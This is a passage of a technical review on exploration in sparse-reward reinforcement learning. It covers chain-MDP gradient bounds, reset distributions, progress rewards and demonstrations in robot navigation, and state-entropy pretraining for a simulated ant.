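which rearranges to h(k+1) − h(k) = 3·[h(k) − h(k−1)]. Each state forward therefore adds three times as much to the chance as the one before it. Since h(0) = 0 and h(n) = 1, these gains add up to 1, so h(1)·(1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ⁿ⁻¹) = 1 and

h(1) = 2/(3ⁿ − 1)

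This is the chance that one outing from the start succeeds. It is 1 in 121 for n = 5, 1 in 29,524 for n = 10 and about 1 in 1.7 billion for n = 20.

The standard budget in *K-Myriad* is ten million steps. An outing averages about three steps, so that budget would allow about 3.3 million outings. An agent that never improved would reach state 10 about 113 times and state 14 about once, and would almost certainly never reach state 20. Ten times as much data would extend its range by only about two states.

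The learning signal is about as weak in the middle of the chain as at either end. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient for each entry is proportional to the share of discounted time spent in that state, multiplied by Q. The agent often visits states near the start, but Q is small there because almost every attempt fails. Q is large near the goal, but the agent rarely gets that far. The agent's chance of getting out to state k is roughly 3⁻ᵏ and its chance of getting from k to n is roughly 3⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾, so the product is about 3⁻ⁿ whatever k is.

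### What the theorem covers

Agarwal and colleagues prove such a result for a chain of H + 2 states, where an agent that reaches the far end can stay there and collect a reward of 1 at every step. They set γ = H/(H+1) and consider any policy that, in every state, gives all actions a nonzero probability and the advancing action a probability below ¼. The length of the gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy's value is at least (H+1)/8 − (H+1)²/3^H below the optimum. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help either.

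The proposition covers derivatives up to order H/(40 log 2H) − 1, so it bounds the ordinary gradient only on chains where H is at least 80 log 2H, or about 562. At that length the bound on the gradient is around 10⁻⁶⁷, while the policy's return is at least 70 below the maximum of about 207. A gradient that small would round to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural network code. For a chain of 20 states the proposition guarantees nothing, and the argument relies on the simple counting above.

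The gradient vanishes because the agent so rarely reaches the far end of a long chain, not because of discounting. With γ = H/(H+1), a reward there still keeps about 37 per cent of its value.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) gives a more general bound on the length of the gradient, ε·R·κ/(1−γ), where ε is the probability of receiving any reward, R is the largest reward and κ is the largest length that ∇log π can have. If the probability of reward falls by a factor of three, so does the bound. The paper assumes that rewards are rare under every policy, including the best one, but the proof only requires them to be rare at every step under the current policy. It also requires a finite κ, which Gaussian noise does not strictly give, because a sufficiently unusual action can make ∇log π arbitrarily large.

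Agarwal and colleagues point out that exploration algorithms such as E³ and R-max solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. R-max treats every action it has not tried enough as if it gave the maximum reward, and plans a route to it. A chain with H = 20 has 88 state-action pairs, none more than 21 steps from the start, so an algorithm that knew the moves were deterministic could try them all in about 2,000 steps. But these methods keep a record for every state, so they don't carry over directly to an ant whose observation consists of 62 continuous numbers, because it almost never sees the same state twice.

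### A random walk with no pull backwards

The chain is harder to cross than open ground because it pulls the agent back towards the start. In a second example without this pull, an agent on a line takes 600 steps, each 0.1 metres forwards or backwards with equal probability. Its typical distance from the start after N steps is 0.1·√N metres, or about 2.4 metres here. The chance that it reaches a given point during the walk is about twice the chance that it ends beyond that point.

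| Distance of the goal | Chance of reaching it in one episode | Expected successes in 300 episodes | In ten million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 41% | 124 | about 6,900 |
| 4.5 metres | 6.6% | 20 | about 1,100 |
| 9 metres | 0.024% | 0.07 | about 4 |

Moving the goal from 2 to 4.5 metres away cuts the successes by a factor of six, and moving it from 4.5 to 9 metres cuts them by a factor of about 275. The ants in *K-Myriad* also did well within 4.5 metres. The match is suggestive, but the step length here is invented, and a real untrained ant moves less purposefully than this walker and has to find a spot on a plane rather than along a chain.

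Simulating more copies at once lets the random walker succeed at greater distances, but the distance grows far more slowly than the number of copies. In the usual arrangement, described in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every copy runs the same current policy, so extra copies from the same start are extra draws from the same distribution. The walker would average one success per round at a distance of about 7.2 metres with 300 copies and about 12 metres with a million, some 3,300 times as many.

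Parallel copies do help when they differ by more than chance. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on ten Atari games and collected 1,024 samples per round in two ways. Using 128 copies for 8 steps each worked better than using 8 copies for 128 steps each, and covered more of the games' states. Mayor and colleagues attribute this partly to a wider range of starting conditions, which a single starting state does not offer.

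### What the discount adds

Discounting shrinks the signal further, since at γ = 0.99 a reward at step 600 is worth only about 0.002. This affects untrained agents most, because they usually reach a distant goal late in the episode, if at all. For the random walker, discounting cuts the expected value of a first arrival about sevenfold at two metres and about 180-fold at nine. An ant that walks steadily at 0.4 metres a second and chooses twelve actions a second, as in *K-Myriad*, covers eight metres in 20 seconds, or 240 steps. It is then within a metre of the nine-metre goal, and the reward is still worth 0.09.

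PPO probably weakens this effect by departing from the gradient formula. The formula discounts twice, once inside Q and once in the weight that each state gets in the average. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) examines the common practice of leaving out the second discount and sampling all recorded states equally. When the goal is far, the policy can learn the most from late actions, just before a lucky arrival. Without the second discount, such an action at step 500 counts as much as an action at step 1, whereas the formula would give it a weight of about 0.007.

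Wang and colleagues prove that policies stored as tables still converge to the best return under this biased update, but they assume that every state has some chance of being a starting state. The ant always starts in the same place, so that assumption does not hold for it.

### Changing the noise

The size of the initial region also depends on how the policy randomises its actions. Most continuous policies draw each action from a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the network's output, so they rarely act far from it. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2022) instead used a Cauchy distribution, which produces actions more than three scale units from its centre about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a Gaussian.

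They tested the idea on small tasks, including a one-legged hopper that earns a reward only after moving two units forward, and reported higher returns on all of them. Swapping one distribution for the other made training unstable on its own, so they added a momentum-based method to steady the gradient estimates. An ant would probably gain less, because its torques have a fixed limit and any extreme sampled action is reduced to full torque.

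How long noise persists may matter more than how large it is. If the random walker kept each direction for ten steps before choosing again, it would still take 600 steps of 0.1 metres, but its chance of reaching nine metres would rise from 0.024 per cent to about 25 per cent. One way to get persistent noise is to add it to the network's weights instead of its actions. Cho and Tran tested such a method, and it struggled on most tasks except two ant mazes. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which does not use weight noise, also did well on those two, so persistence was probably not the reason for the method's success there.

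How much noise is best depends on how far away the goal is. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model of this exactly. An agent chooses a sequence of velocities, ends up at their sum, and earns a reward that is high only close to a target. When the target is far from where the agent first tends to end up, the learning time is proportional to

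e^(x²/2) / x²

where x is the initial distance divided by a width that combines the size of the target and the spread of the noise. By their exact formula, moving the target from four widths away to six makes learning take about 9,000 times as long. Cutting the same journey into more time steps, with the total noise held fixed, hardly changes the learning time. On the chain, distance and number of steps are the same thing. This model separates them, and distance does the damage.

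If the agent always matches its noise to the distance it still has to cover, the learning time grows only with the cube of that distance. But the best noise also points along the line to the target, so choosing it requires knowing where the target is. Vastola and Rajan found that a similar effect can arise on its own when the target moves from episode to episode and the agent observes features that predict its location. Early in training, the weights on those features drift away from their correct values, which spreads the agent's endpoints more widely and produces more hits.

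They warn that the model is simple. The policy is linear, each time step has its own parameters, and actions do not affect what the agent observes next. Velocities move the agent directly, whereas an ant has to coordinate eight torques to move, so a long episode may hinder the ant's learning more than the model suggests. The model also follows the average update, without sampling noise. A real learner with a finite batch would often see no reward at all.

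### Starting from more places

Agarwal and colleagues measure the difficulty of exploration with the distribution mismatch coefficient. This is the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of discounted time the best policy spends in a state and the probability that a training episode starts there. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, notes that a coefficient of this kind is finite only if training can start in every state the best policy visits, and that it is at most the number of states if episodes start uniformly at random. On a chain where every episode starts in state 0, the coefficient is infinite. With uniform starts on a 22-state chain, it is at most 22.

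The coefficient determines what we can conclude from a small gradient. For a policy stored as a table, the shortfall from the best return is at most 1/(1−γ) times the coefficient times the largest improvement, as estimated from the gradient, in any allowed direction. A tiny gradient therefore means the policy is nearly optimal if the coefficient is moderate, but we can conclude nothing from it if the coefficient is infinite.

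On the chain, an episode that starts one state short of the goal has a one-in-four chance of a reward on its next move, so the agent soon learns to advance there. Episodes that start two states back then earn rewards more often, and the agent gradually learns to advance from states closer to state 0. Training this way does not distort the final policy, because in such problems a single policy is best from every starting state.

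The guarantee describes how the number of updates grows, but it is not a useful estimate of how many updates a real run needs. With 22 states, four actions, uniform starts and an error of 1, the bound from Agarwal and colleagues is more than 200 trillion updates. Xiao proves a bound with better dependence on the discount and the error, but it is still a worst-case bound.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used the idea with PPO in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robot arms from four kinds of starting state: reaching for an object, close to it, holding it, and with the object almost in place. The arms learned long assembly tasks without demonstrations or an easy-to-hard curriculum. The researchers also rewarded the arms for bringing the object closer to its goal, so the starting states alone don't explain the result.

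*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) tested sparse reward more directly. Apart from small terms that regulated its movements, the robot received a reward only for success at the end of an episode. With about a million parallel copies of the environment and starting states drawn uniformly from a wide set, PPO threaded a nut onto a bolt only 6 per cent of the time. When sampling favoured starting states from which the current policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, PPO succeeded 70 per cent of the time. On an easier task, fitting a rod into a hole, uniform sampling failed completely with about 32,000 copies but succeeded 98 per cent of the time with about 256,000.

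Starting episodes from uniformly random states can therefore stop training time from growing exponentially with distance, but training can still take a long time. A robot has a vast number of states, and from many of them it either already reaches the goal reliably or still almost never does. Gradually moving the starting state towards or away from the goal is itself a curriculum. A simulator can start a robot in any state, but a physical robot has to reach its starting state by itself.

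### Building the starting states from earlier policies

A policy cover lets an agent start training from many different states without a simulator that can place it anywhere. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every episode begins in the same state. It keeps the policies it has learned so far, called the cover, and runs them to reach a range of states from which to train the next policy. It gives the new policy a bonus reward for visiting states the cover rarely reaches, then adds that policy to the cover. Because the old policies stay, the agent does not forget how to reach earlier states.

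On the illustrative chain, learning in stages avoids exponential growth in the number of outings. Suppose the agent first learns to reach state 5, then starts its outings from there to find state 10, and so on to state 20. The first stage succeeds once in 121 outings. By the same recursion, the chance of getting from one of these states to the next before falling back to 0 is about 1 in 243, so the four stages together would take about 850 outings on average, not counting the time spent walking to each starting state and learning each stage. Reaching state 20 directly from state 0 would take 1.7 billion outings. For problems with a finite list of states, the algorithm provably needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas ordinary policy gradient methods can need exponentially many.

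Cho and Tran take a related approach but don't keep old policies. Their method makes several copies of the current policy and trains each for five updates on its own artificial reward for spreading out through the environment. It then computes how to change the original policy's weights so that the copies would collect more of the real reward. The learning signal comes from the states the copies reach, which may be well beyond the original's range.

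They compared this with PPO and other methods on nine sparse-reward tasks, with ten runs per task, and included the data used to build the artificial rewards in their method's sample count. Their method reached the highest final performance on seven tasks and matched one or two other methods on the other two. Across three increasingly complex ant mazes, PPO's final performance fell while theirs stayed high. PPO learned the simplest ant maze with fewer samples than their method, so the extra exploration helped mainly in the harder mazes.

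## Indoor navigation with progress rewards and human demonstrations

On the chain of states, an agent learns nothing until it first reaches the goal. A designer who knows how far away the goal is can reward every step towards it. In simulated buildings, PPO agents trained from scratch with such a reward reach goals more than 20 metres away. Rewarding progress is harder when the agent has to search for its goal, and in such tasks researchers have often started from human demonstrations.

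### Point-goal navigation

In point-goal navigation, a simulated robot starts at a random place in a building and has to reach given coordinates without a map, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east of its starting point. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained PPO agents on this task in 3D scans of real buildings. The robot can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. It has a depth camera and a sensor that tracks its position and heading, so it always has the goal's direction and straight-line distance.

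An untrained policy that chose among the four actions with equal probability would move forward only once, on average, before it chose to stop and ended the episode. Its initial reachable region is tiny. But the reward at each step was

(old distance − new distance) − 0.01

where distance is geodesic, the length of the shortest walkable route around walls and furniture. A forward move along that route earns 0.24, a move straight back costs 0.26 and a turn costs 0.01. PPO can learn from these differences in its first batch of data, even if no robot gets anywhere near its goal. The reward more or less contains the route, so it removes the exploration problem instead of solving it. PPO still has to learn which camera images and compass readings go with a rewarded move.

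At the end of an episode, the robot also earned a reward of 2.5 times its SPL (success weighted by path length). SPL is 0 if the robot fails, and otherwise it is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the robot's route.

Wijmans and colleagues trained for 2.5 billion steps, which took less than three days on 64 graphics cards. This was 250 times the standard number of training steps for the ants in *K-Myriad*. In buildings it had never seen, their best agent reached the goal in 99.7 per cent of validation episodes and 98.0 per cent of test episodes, with an SPL of 0.969 and 0.948. A random policy succeeded 3 per cent of the time and a simple goal-following rule 23 per cent. Training reached 90 per cent of peak performance after 100 million steps.

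Most validation trips were between 2 and 12 metres long, but the agent's SPL was still about 0.95 on trips of 20 to 25 metres. On a separate set of longer trips, it succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time. An agent with only the position sensor and no camera reached 97.3 per cent of the validation goals, but its SPL was only 0.3 on the 20-to-25-metre trips. These results don't measure horizon generalisation, because the training did not exclude long trips.

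These goals are also fewer steps away than their distance in metres suggests. Travelling twenty metres takes 80 forward moves plus some turns, compared with 600 steps for a walking ant. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end therefore keeps up to 45 per cent of its value for the robot, but almost none for the ant. The robot doesn't have to learn to walk either.

The random starting places probably helped too, as they do on the chain, so the reward may not explain all of the success. However, when *GridToPix* (Jain, 2021) trained point-goal agents with a reward only at the end of the episode, their SPL was 0. Training a policy in simple gridworlds first, still with only the final reward, and then training the visual agent to copy it raised the SPL to 0.64.

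A progress reward doesn't make up for missing information. Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent with a colour camera and no position sensor. Its SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

### PPO against cloned shortest paths

If the designer already knows the shortest route to every goal, showing that route to the agent may seem simpler. Behaviour cloning does this by training a network to output the action a demonstrator took in each situation. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared behaviour cloning with PPO on point-goal navigation.

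Song sampled 2,000 pairs of start and goal in each of four scanned buildings. The cloned agent learned from the shortest path for every pair, while the PPO agent practised on the same pairs with a progress reward much like the one in *DD-PPO*. Both policies had the same network architecture. When Song removed the distance term from PPO's reward, the agent failed completely.

The cloned agent did better than the PPO agent on the training pairs, with about 96 per cent success and an SPL 13 points higher. The PPO agent did better on new pairs. It reached 96.75 per cent of the goals in new pairs from the same four buildings, and also beat the cloned agent on 994 pairs in 14 buildings that neither had seen. Doubling the number of demonstrated paths nearly closed the gap in SPL but left a large gap in success.

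Song's explanation is that PPO combines pieces of earlier trips, most of them failures, into routes it has never taken as a whole. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out two other explanations. The cloned agent saw only perfect trips, so it had no examples of getting back on course after a wrong turn, while PPO practised on its own mistakes. PPO also had more data. Either difference could produce a gap in success without recombination.

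Song did not vary path length or break the results down by it, so we can't tell whether PPO's advantage grows with distance. A smaller test in the same study is more relevant to distant goals. In a single room, Song gave PPO the goal as a fixed position on the floor instead of a position relative to the robot. This lowered the success rate by 40 per cent, which was as bad as withholding the goal. Point-goal navigation seems to be learnable partly because the observation always gives the direction to the goal.

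### Searching for an object

In object-goal navigation, a robot must find any instance of a given object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar building. It knows its position relative to its start but not where the beds are. The simulator has their locations, so a designer could reward progress towards the nearest one. *THDA* (Maksymets, 2021) argues against this because the reward penalises exploration. A robot that checks the wrong room loses reward on the way in, although it could not have known the bed was elsewhere. With a limited set of training buildings, it gets more reward by memorising the layouts than by learning how to search. *THDA* proposes rewarding the robot for exploring until the object comes into view, then for approaching it quickly.

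The usual progress reward makes this worse because it leaves out the discount factor γ from the formula that keeps extra rewards from changing the best policy. With γ = 0.99, it equals the reward from that formula minus 1 per cent of the remaining distance at every step. Ten metres from the object, this subtracts 0.1 per step, ten times the explicit step penalty of 0.01. A robot that knows where to go is only pushed to get there faster, but one that has to search is penalised for every step it spends far from the object.

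Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, in *PIRLNav* (2023), avoided the problem with a sparse reward. PPO from scratch then failed to get started, as the chain would predict. So they collected 77,000 demonstrations from people who steered the robot through a web interface, which took about 2,378 hours, or just under two minutes each. They cloned these, and then continued training with PPO and the sparse reward for 300 million steps. The success rates are for validation buildings:

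| Human demonstrations | After cloning | After PPO fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 52.0% | 61.9% |
| 35,000 | – | 66.4% |
| 77,000 | 64.1% | 70.4% |

A policy cloned from 20,000 demonstrations finds the object in about half its episodes, so PPO gets frequent rewards from the start, whereas the same sparse reward was useless to a random policy. PPO also needs a value network, which cloning does not train. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore froze the policy for the first 8 million steps while they trained a value network to predict its returns, then raised the policy's learning rate gradually. Without these precautions, fine-tuning increased the cloned policy's 52.0 per cent success rate by 1.6 points instead of 9.9.

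Additional demonstrations helped less and less. Going from 20,000 to 35,000 demonstrations added 4.5 points, or 0.3 per thousand, and going from 35,000 to 77,000 added 4.0 points, or 0.1 per thousand. The gain from PPO also shrank, from about 10 points to 6.3.

The kind of demonstration mattered more than the number. Ramrakhya and colleagues also cloned 240,000 shortest paths, which gave 6.4 per cent success, and 70,000 trips by a program that explored systematically until it saw the object, which gave 44.9 per cent. A shortest path shows the robot going straight to a bed it can't yet see, which a policy can't imitate without a map. To separate the effect of demonstration quality from that of the starting success rate, they picked cloned policies that all succeeded in about 48 per cent of a set of training episodes and fine-tuned each one. The policy that had copied people rose to 66.1 per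 cent in validation buildings, against 51.3 per cent for the exploring program and 43.6 per cent for shortest paths. So besides bringing the robot near some goals, human demonstrations contain a way of searching that carries over to new buildings.

Behavior cloning is a form of pretraining in that it comes before training on the reward, but it is expensive and gives the agent a lot of help, because people must demonstrate the same task the agent will face.

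### Object search from scratch

*PIRLNav* shows that PPO fails on object search from scratch with a sparse reward. It is tempting to conclude that object search needs demonstrations, but Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PoliFormer*, managed without them. They trained a large network with PPO and reached 85.5 per cent success on a benchmark called CHORES-S. A similar network that had cloned shortest paths reached 57 per cent, and 60 per cent with 23 times as many paths. (The image-processing part of the PPO network was an existing pretrained model, which they kept frozen. Only the rest started from scratch.)

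Their reward was 10 for success, −0.01 per step, and a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the object. The robot earned the bonus only when it got closer to the object than it had been before in the episode. Moving away brought no penalty beyond the 0.01 per step, so the robot lost little reward by checking the wrong room. They also trained in 150,000 computer-generated houses, far too many to memorise easily, and used hundreds of millions of steps. It is hard to say how much each of these choices contributed, and the two benchmarks differ too much to compare 85.5 per cent with the figures from *PIRLNav*.

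Zeng and colleagues broke down success by distance, using 2,000 episodes at each level. Their agent succeeded in 89.0 per cent of episodes when the shortest route was 1 to 3 metres and 72.3 per cent when it was over 10 metres. The cloned agent fell from 62.9 to 34.1 per cent. Success therefore still falls with distance, even after a progress reward has solved the problem of getting started. Part of the reason is memory, since after visiting more than four rooms the PPO agent tends to return to ones it has already searched.

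### The need for a distance oracle

A drawback of progress rewards is that they require a measure of distance to the goal. Geodesic distance requires a complete map of every training building, while straight-line distance requires only the goal's position but can trap the robot behind a wall. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) addresses this problem by running two attempts at the same goal from the same start. It uses the place where the closer attempt ended as an estimate of where the robot gets trapped, and rewards the agent for moving away from it. Zeng and colleagues' rule removes the penalty for a detour, but a robot stuck behind a wall still keeps the reward it earned on the way there.

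Even a correct geodesic reward has side effects. *Think before Go* (2026), on finding the place shown in a photograph, notes that the reward measures progress over only one step and that agents unsure of the way can move back and forth. *GLST* (2026) rewards the agent only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before, partly to stop this.

A simulator already has the map, and the robot doesn't need it after training because it no longer receives a reward. A policy that takes the distance to the goal as an input is harder to deploy, because it still needs that distance after training. *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) trained a network on about 3,000 hours of video to estimate how many steps separate the current view from a goal image. It separately trained a PPO policy in simulation on true distances, with added noise that imitated the network's typical mistakes, then replaced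 the true distances with the network's estimates without further training. The policy succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time in one set of scanned buildings and 88 per cent of the time on a physical robot. A policy trained with generic noise succeeded 4.9 per cent of the time in the same buildings. A learned distance can therefore replace the true one when the robot is in use, but the training still depended on true distances. An agent learning in an unmapped place doesn't have them, so it faces the full exploration problem.

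### Where these tasks stand in 2026

Milikic and colleagues call point-goal navigation with a position sensor "largely solved", but the progress reward is still used. *RVN-Bench* (2026) uses nearly the same formula with a penalty for collisions. *ZeroVLN* (2026) applies a progress reward to pretrained vision-language models, which take in images and text, so that the models can still learn when every attempt at a long task fails.

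According to *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the dominant approach to object search is to train a pretrained vision-language model to imitate expert trips. The 3.1 million demonstrations used in *StopWatch* came from an exploration program, not from people. In *PIRLNav*, an agent trained to imitate such a program stopped improving at about 70,000 trips, but its network was much smaller and had no prior knowledge of language. The *StopWatch* system succeeds 83.0 per cent of the time on the six-category search task in HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), a system built around a general vision-language model, reports 81.1 per cent on HM3D-v2.

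Distance no longer seems to be the main obstacle in this work. When Liu and colleagues tested a cloned policy on kinds of object that had never been goals in training, it came within 25 centimetres of a goal object in 76 per cent of episodes but succeeded in only 52 per cent, mostly because it walked past without stopping. Given the true list of objects in view and the true distance to the goal, the same policy succeeded in 89 per cent. Labelling errors also caused some successes to be recorded as failures. Liu and colleagues threw out 23 per cent of the episodes in one widely used test set because of such errors, and Ramrakhya and colleagues traced 27 per cent of their agent's failures to missing labels, so the success rates in the *PIRLNav* table are probably too low.

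## Pretraining the ant to cover more ground before any goal is set

Pretraining can give an ant a head start without progress rewards, which require someone to measure the distance to the goal, or demonstrations, which require people who can already do the task. Researchers first train the ant in a simulator, with no goal or task reward, to spread its visits over as many states as it can. They then choose a goal and continue training from the resulting policy. If that policy sometimes reaches the goal, the first batch of data already includes the sparse reward.

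### Measuring coverage

The usual measure of coverage is state entropy. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the ant spends in state s, averaged over many episodes. Then

H = −Σ d(s) · ln d(s)

Suppose the ground has four patches. An ant that spends 97 per cent of its time on one patch and 1 per cent on each of the others has an entropy H of 0.17. An ant that divides its time equally has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, the most that four patches allow. e^H is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of patches covered, which is 1.2 for the first ant and 4 for the second.

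An even spread is the cautious choice when nobody knows where the goal will be. An ant that spends a share d of its time on a patch visits it about once every 1/d steps. If the goal is on a patch the first ant rarely visits, that ant takes about 100 steps to get a reward, while the evenly spread ant takes about four wherever the goal is. *SEMDICE* (2025) proves a version of this for agents that are penalized for departing from their pretrained behaviour. For these agents, a uniform distribution over states gives the smallest shortfall under the worst possible reward. The argument covers only the worst case. If all the goals will lie in a ring around the start, some of the time spent covering the middle is wasted.

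Only the finished policy's coverage counts. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) points out that many reward-free methods reach varied states over the course of training, while each policy along the way stays in a small area.

### Estimating entropy from four ants

Because an ant almost never visits the same state twice, researchers can't count its visits and estimate the entropy from distances instead. Around each of N recorded states they draw a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour. A small ball means a crowded spot. If V is the ball's volume, the density there is about k/(N·V), and entropy is the average of minus the log density:

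H ≈ average of ln(N·V/k) + ln k − Ψ(k)

Ψ is the digamma function, and the last two terms correct a bias that depends only on k. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) drops every term that doesn't depend on the policy, which leaves the average log distance to the k-th neighbour.

Here is that average for four ants on a plane, with positions in metres:

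| Positions | Average log distance, k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (4, 4) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1), (4, 4) | −1.30 | −1.12 |
| (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (4, 0), (4.1, 0) | −2.30 | 1.37 |

In the middle row one ant has walked far away, but because of the logarithm its distance doesn't make up for the three that stayed near the start. In the bottom row, with k = 1, each ant's ball reaches only the ant beside it, so two pairs four metres apart score as badly as one tight cluster. With k = 2 the balls reach across the gap, so the distance between the pairs raises the score.

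Four points are far too few for the absolute value to be meaningful. For the square in the top row, the full formula with k = 1 gives 5.9, the entropy of an even spread over about 360 square metres, although the ants stand at the corners of a 16-square-metre plot. The estimate approaches the true entropy as the number of samples grows, and real training rounds use thousands of states or more.

The logarithm also explains why this kind of training gets started when training towards a distant goal doesn't. Doubling the gap between neighbours counts the same whether it goes from 10 to 20 centimetres or from 4 to 8 metres. If one untrained ant lurches 20 centimetres farther than the rest, its neighbours are far away for that batch, and the actions that took it there get credit at once. On the chain of states, reaching state 3 when most outings turn back at 1 or 2 would raise the entropy in the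 same way, however far away state 20 is.

### From distances to a better policy

The simplest way to use the estimate is to reward the agent for it. Seo and colleagues give each step a reward of ln(distance to the k-th neighbour + 1). Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, average the distances to all k neighbours, which they found more stable. Both rewards are dense, any standard algorithm can maximise them, and the designer can write them without knowing the goal.

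Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, skip the reward and follow the gradient of the state entropy directly. Their method, MEPOL, repeats a cycle much like PPO's. For the ant, each round runs the current policy for 20 episodes of 500 steps and finds the nearest neighbours of all 10,000 states. For a slightly changed network, MEPOL then computes how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the actions that led to each state. It uses these ratios to weight the states in the entropy estimate, so it can estimate the new policy's entropy without running it. MEPOL takes up to 30 gradient steps to increase this estimate, stopping early if the estimated distribution of states has shifted too far from the recorded one, because the ratios then become unreliable. It then discards the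 data and starts the next round, for a total of 2,000 rounds and 20 million environment steps.

Mutti and colleagues divided the ground into cells and used entropy to measure how evenly the pretrained ant spread over them. Its entropy was 3.67, equivalent to visiting about 39 cells equally often. An ant acting at random scored 1.86, equivalent to about 6 cells. MaxEnt, an earlier method that trains a mixture of policies, reached 1.92, hardly better than random.

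### MEPOL on sparse tasks

Mutti and colleagues tested whether this coverage helps with a later task by training the ant with TRPO, a close relative of PPO with no special exploration mechanism. Training started from either the MEPOL policy or random weights. The ant had three tasks, each with a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. In Escape it starts on its back and must turn upright, in Jump it must rise more than three units off the ground, and in Navigate it must get more than seven units from its starting point.

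Mutti and colleagues also trained four other algorithms from scratch. SAC rewards varied actions, SMM adds a bonus tied to state entropy, ICM adds one for states that the agent predicts badly, and Pseudocount adds one for rarely visited states. Over eight runs per method, TRPO starting from the MEPOL policy did very well on all the tasks, while the agents trained from scratch struggled badly. SMM was a weak baseline, though, since they could not get it to do much better than a random policy when they tested it on coverage alone.

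Navigate is also easier than reaching a particular place, because the ant can succeed by going more than seven units in any direction. For this task Mutti and colleagues had pretrained the ant to spread only its horizontal position, which is nearly the behaviour that Navigate rewards. A second ant, pretrained to spread its position, height and body orientation, also did well on Navigate but learned more slowly. Choosing which numbers go into the distance involves guessing what future tasks will require. In Escape, the ant that had practised many orientations could turn upright before any training on the reward.

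The length of the pretraining episodes also matters. Mutti and colleagues trained a simple agent to cover four rooms joined by hallways, using various episode lengths, and then let it run for longer. The agent trained on 200-step episodes crowded into the places that were easy to reach, and its coverage got worse with more time. Because 200 steps were too few to cover all four rooms evenly, it had learned to concentrate on the nearby ones. A simulated humanoid on open ground, however, kept spreading out when it had more time. For distant goals behind obstacles, pretraining episodes need to be about as long as the trips the agent will later have to make.

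### One policy or fifty

A single policy that covers everything has to be a generalist. Even if it visits the goal region, it spends most of its time elsewhere. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, instead trained several policies to cover the states jointly, and split the joint entropy into two parts:

entropy of all policies together = average entropy of each + average divergence of each from the whole

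The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the states a policy visits differ from those visited by the group as a whole. If ten policies are identical, it is zero. If each covers a separate corridor evenly, it is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the group covers ten times as much as any member. A group can therefore reach high entropy even if each member covers only one region well.

*K-Myriad* applies this to the ant at scale. Fifty full networks would use too much memory, so the policies share a two-layer trunk and each has its own small output layer, or head, which gives the mean and spread of its actions. A thousand ants run in parallel, split evenly among one, ten or fifty heads. Each of the 200 pretraining rounds collects 600,000 states, uses the distance from each state to its fifth-nearest neighbour to estimate the entropy of the whole collection, and takes one gradient step to increase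 it. The neighbour may come from an ant with a different head, so each head is rewarded for reaching states the others don't.

Whether a single policy or several heads cover more ground depends on the terrain. On flat ground and in a maze, the single policy had the highest entropy, ten heads came close and fifty lagged behind. De Paola and colleagues attribute the fifty heads' lower entropy to limited data, since each head learns from a fiftieth of the ants. Training five times longer on flat ground narrowed the gap but did not close it. On pyramids and in caves, where the ant has to climb or descend, the fifty heads did better and needed fewer samples.

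The heads were less specialised than one might expect with fifty of them. De Paola and colleagues measured specialisation by how far each head's states diverged from those of the other heads.

| | Flat ground | Maze | Pyramids | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 50 heads | 1.33 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 1.04 |

These values limit the diversity term in the formula above. On flat ground, the fifty heads together could cover at most about 3.7 times as much as a typical head, compared with 50 times if each head covered a separate region. On the pyramids the limit is about 2.4 times. Specialisation was also greatest on flat ground, where it brought no gain in total entropy. A policy that can walk in all directions on a plain gains little from additional heads. Uneven ground probably calls for different movements in different places, which one policy has trouble learning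 at once.

### Choosing a head and training it on the goal

For each goal, De Paola and colleagues tried all fifty heads, kept the one with the highest success rate and fine-tuned it with PPO. They compared this with fine-tuning the single pretrained policy and with training from random weights. The goals lay in the distant ring, where their comparison of near and far goals showed that PPO from scratch does badly.

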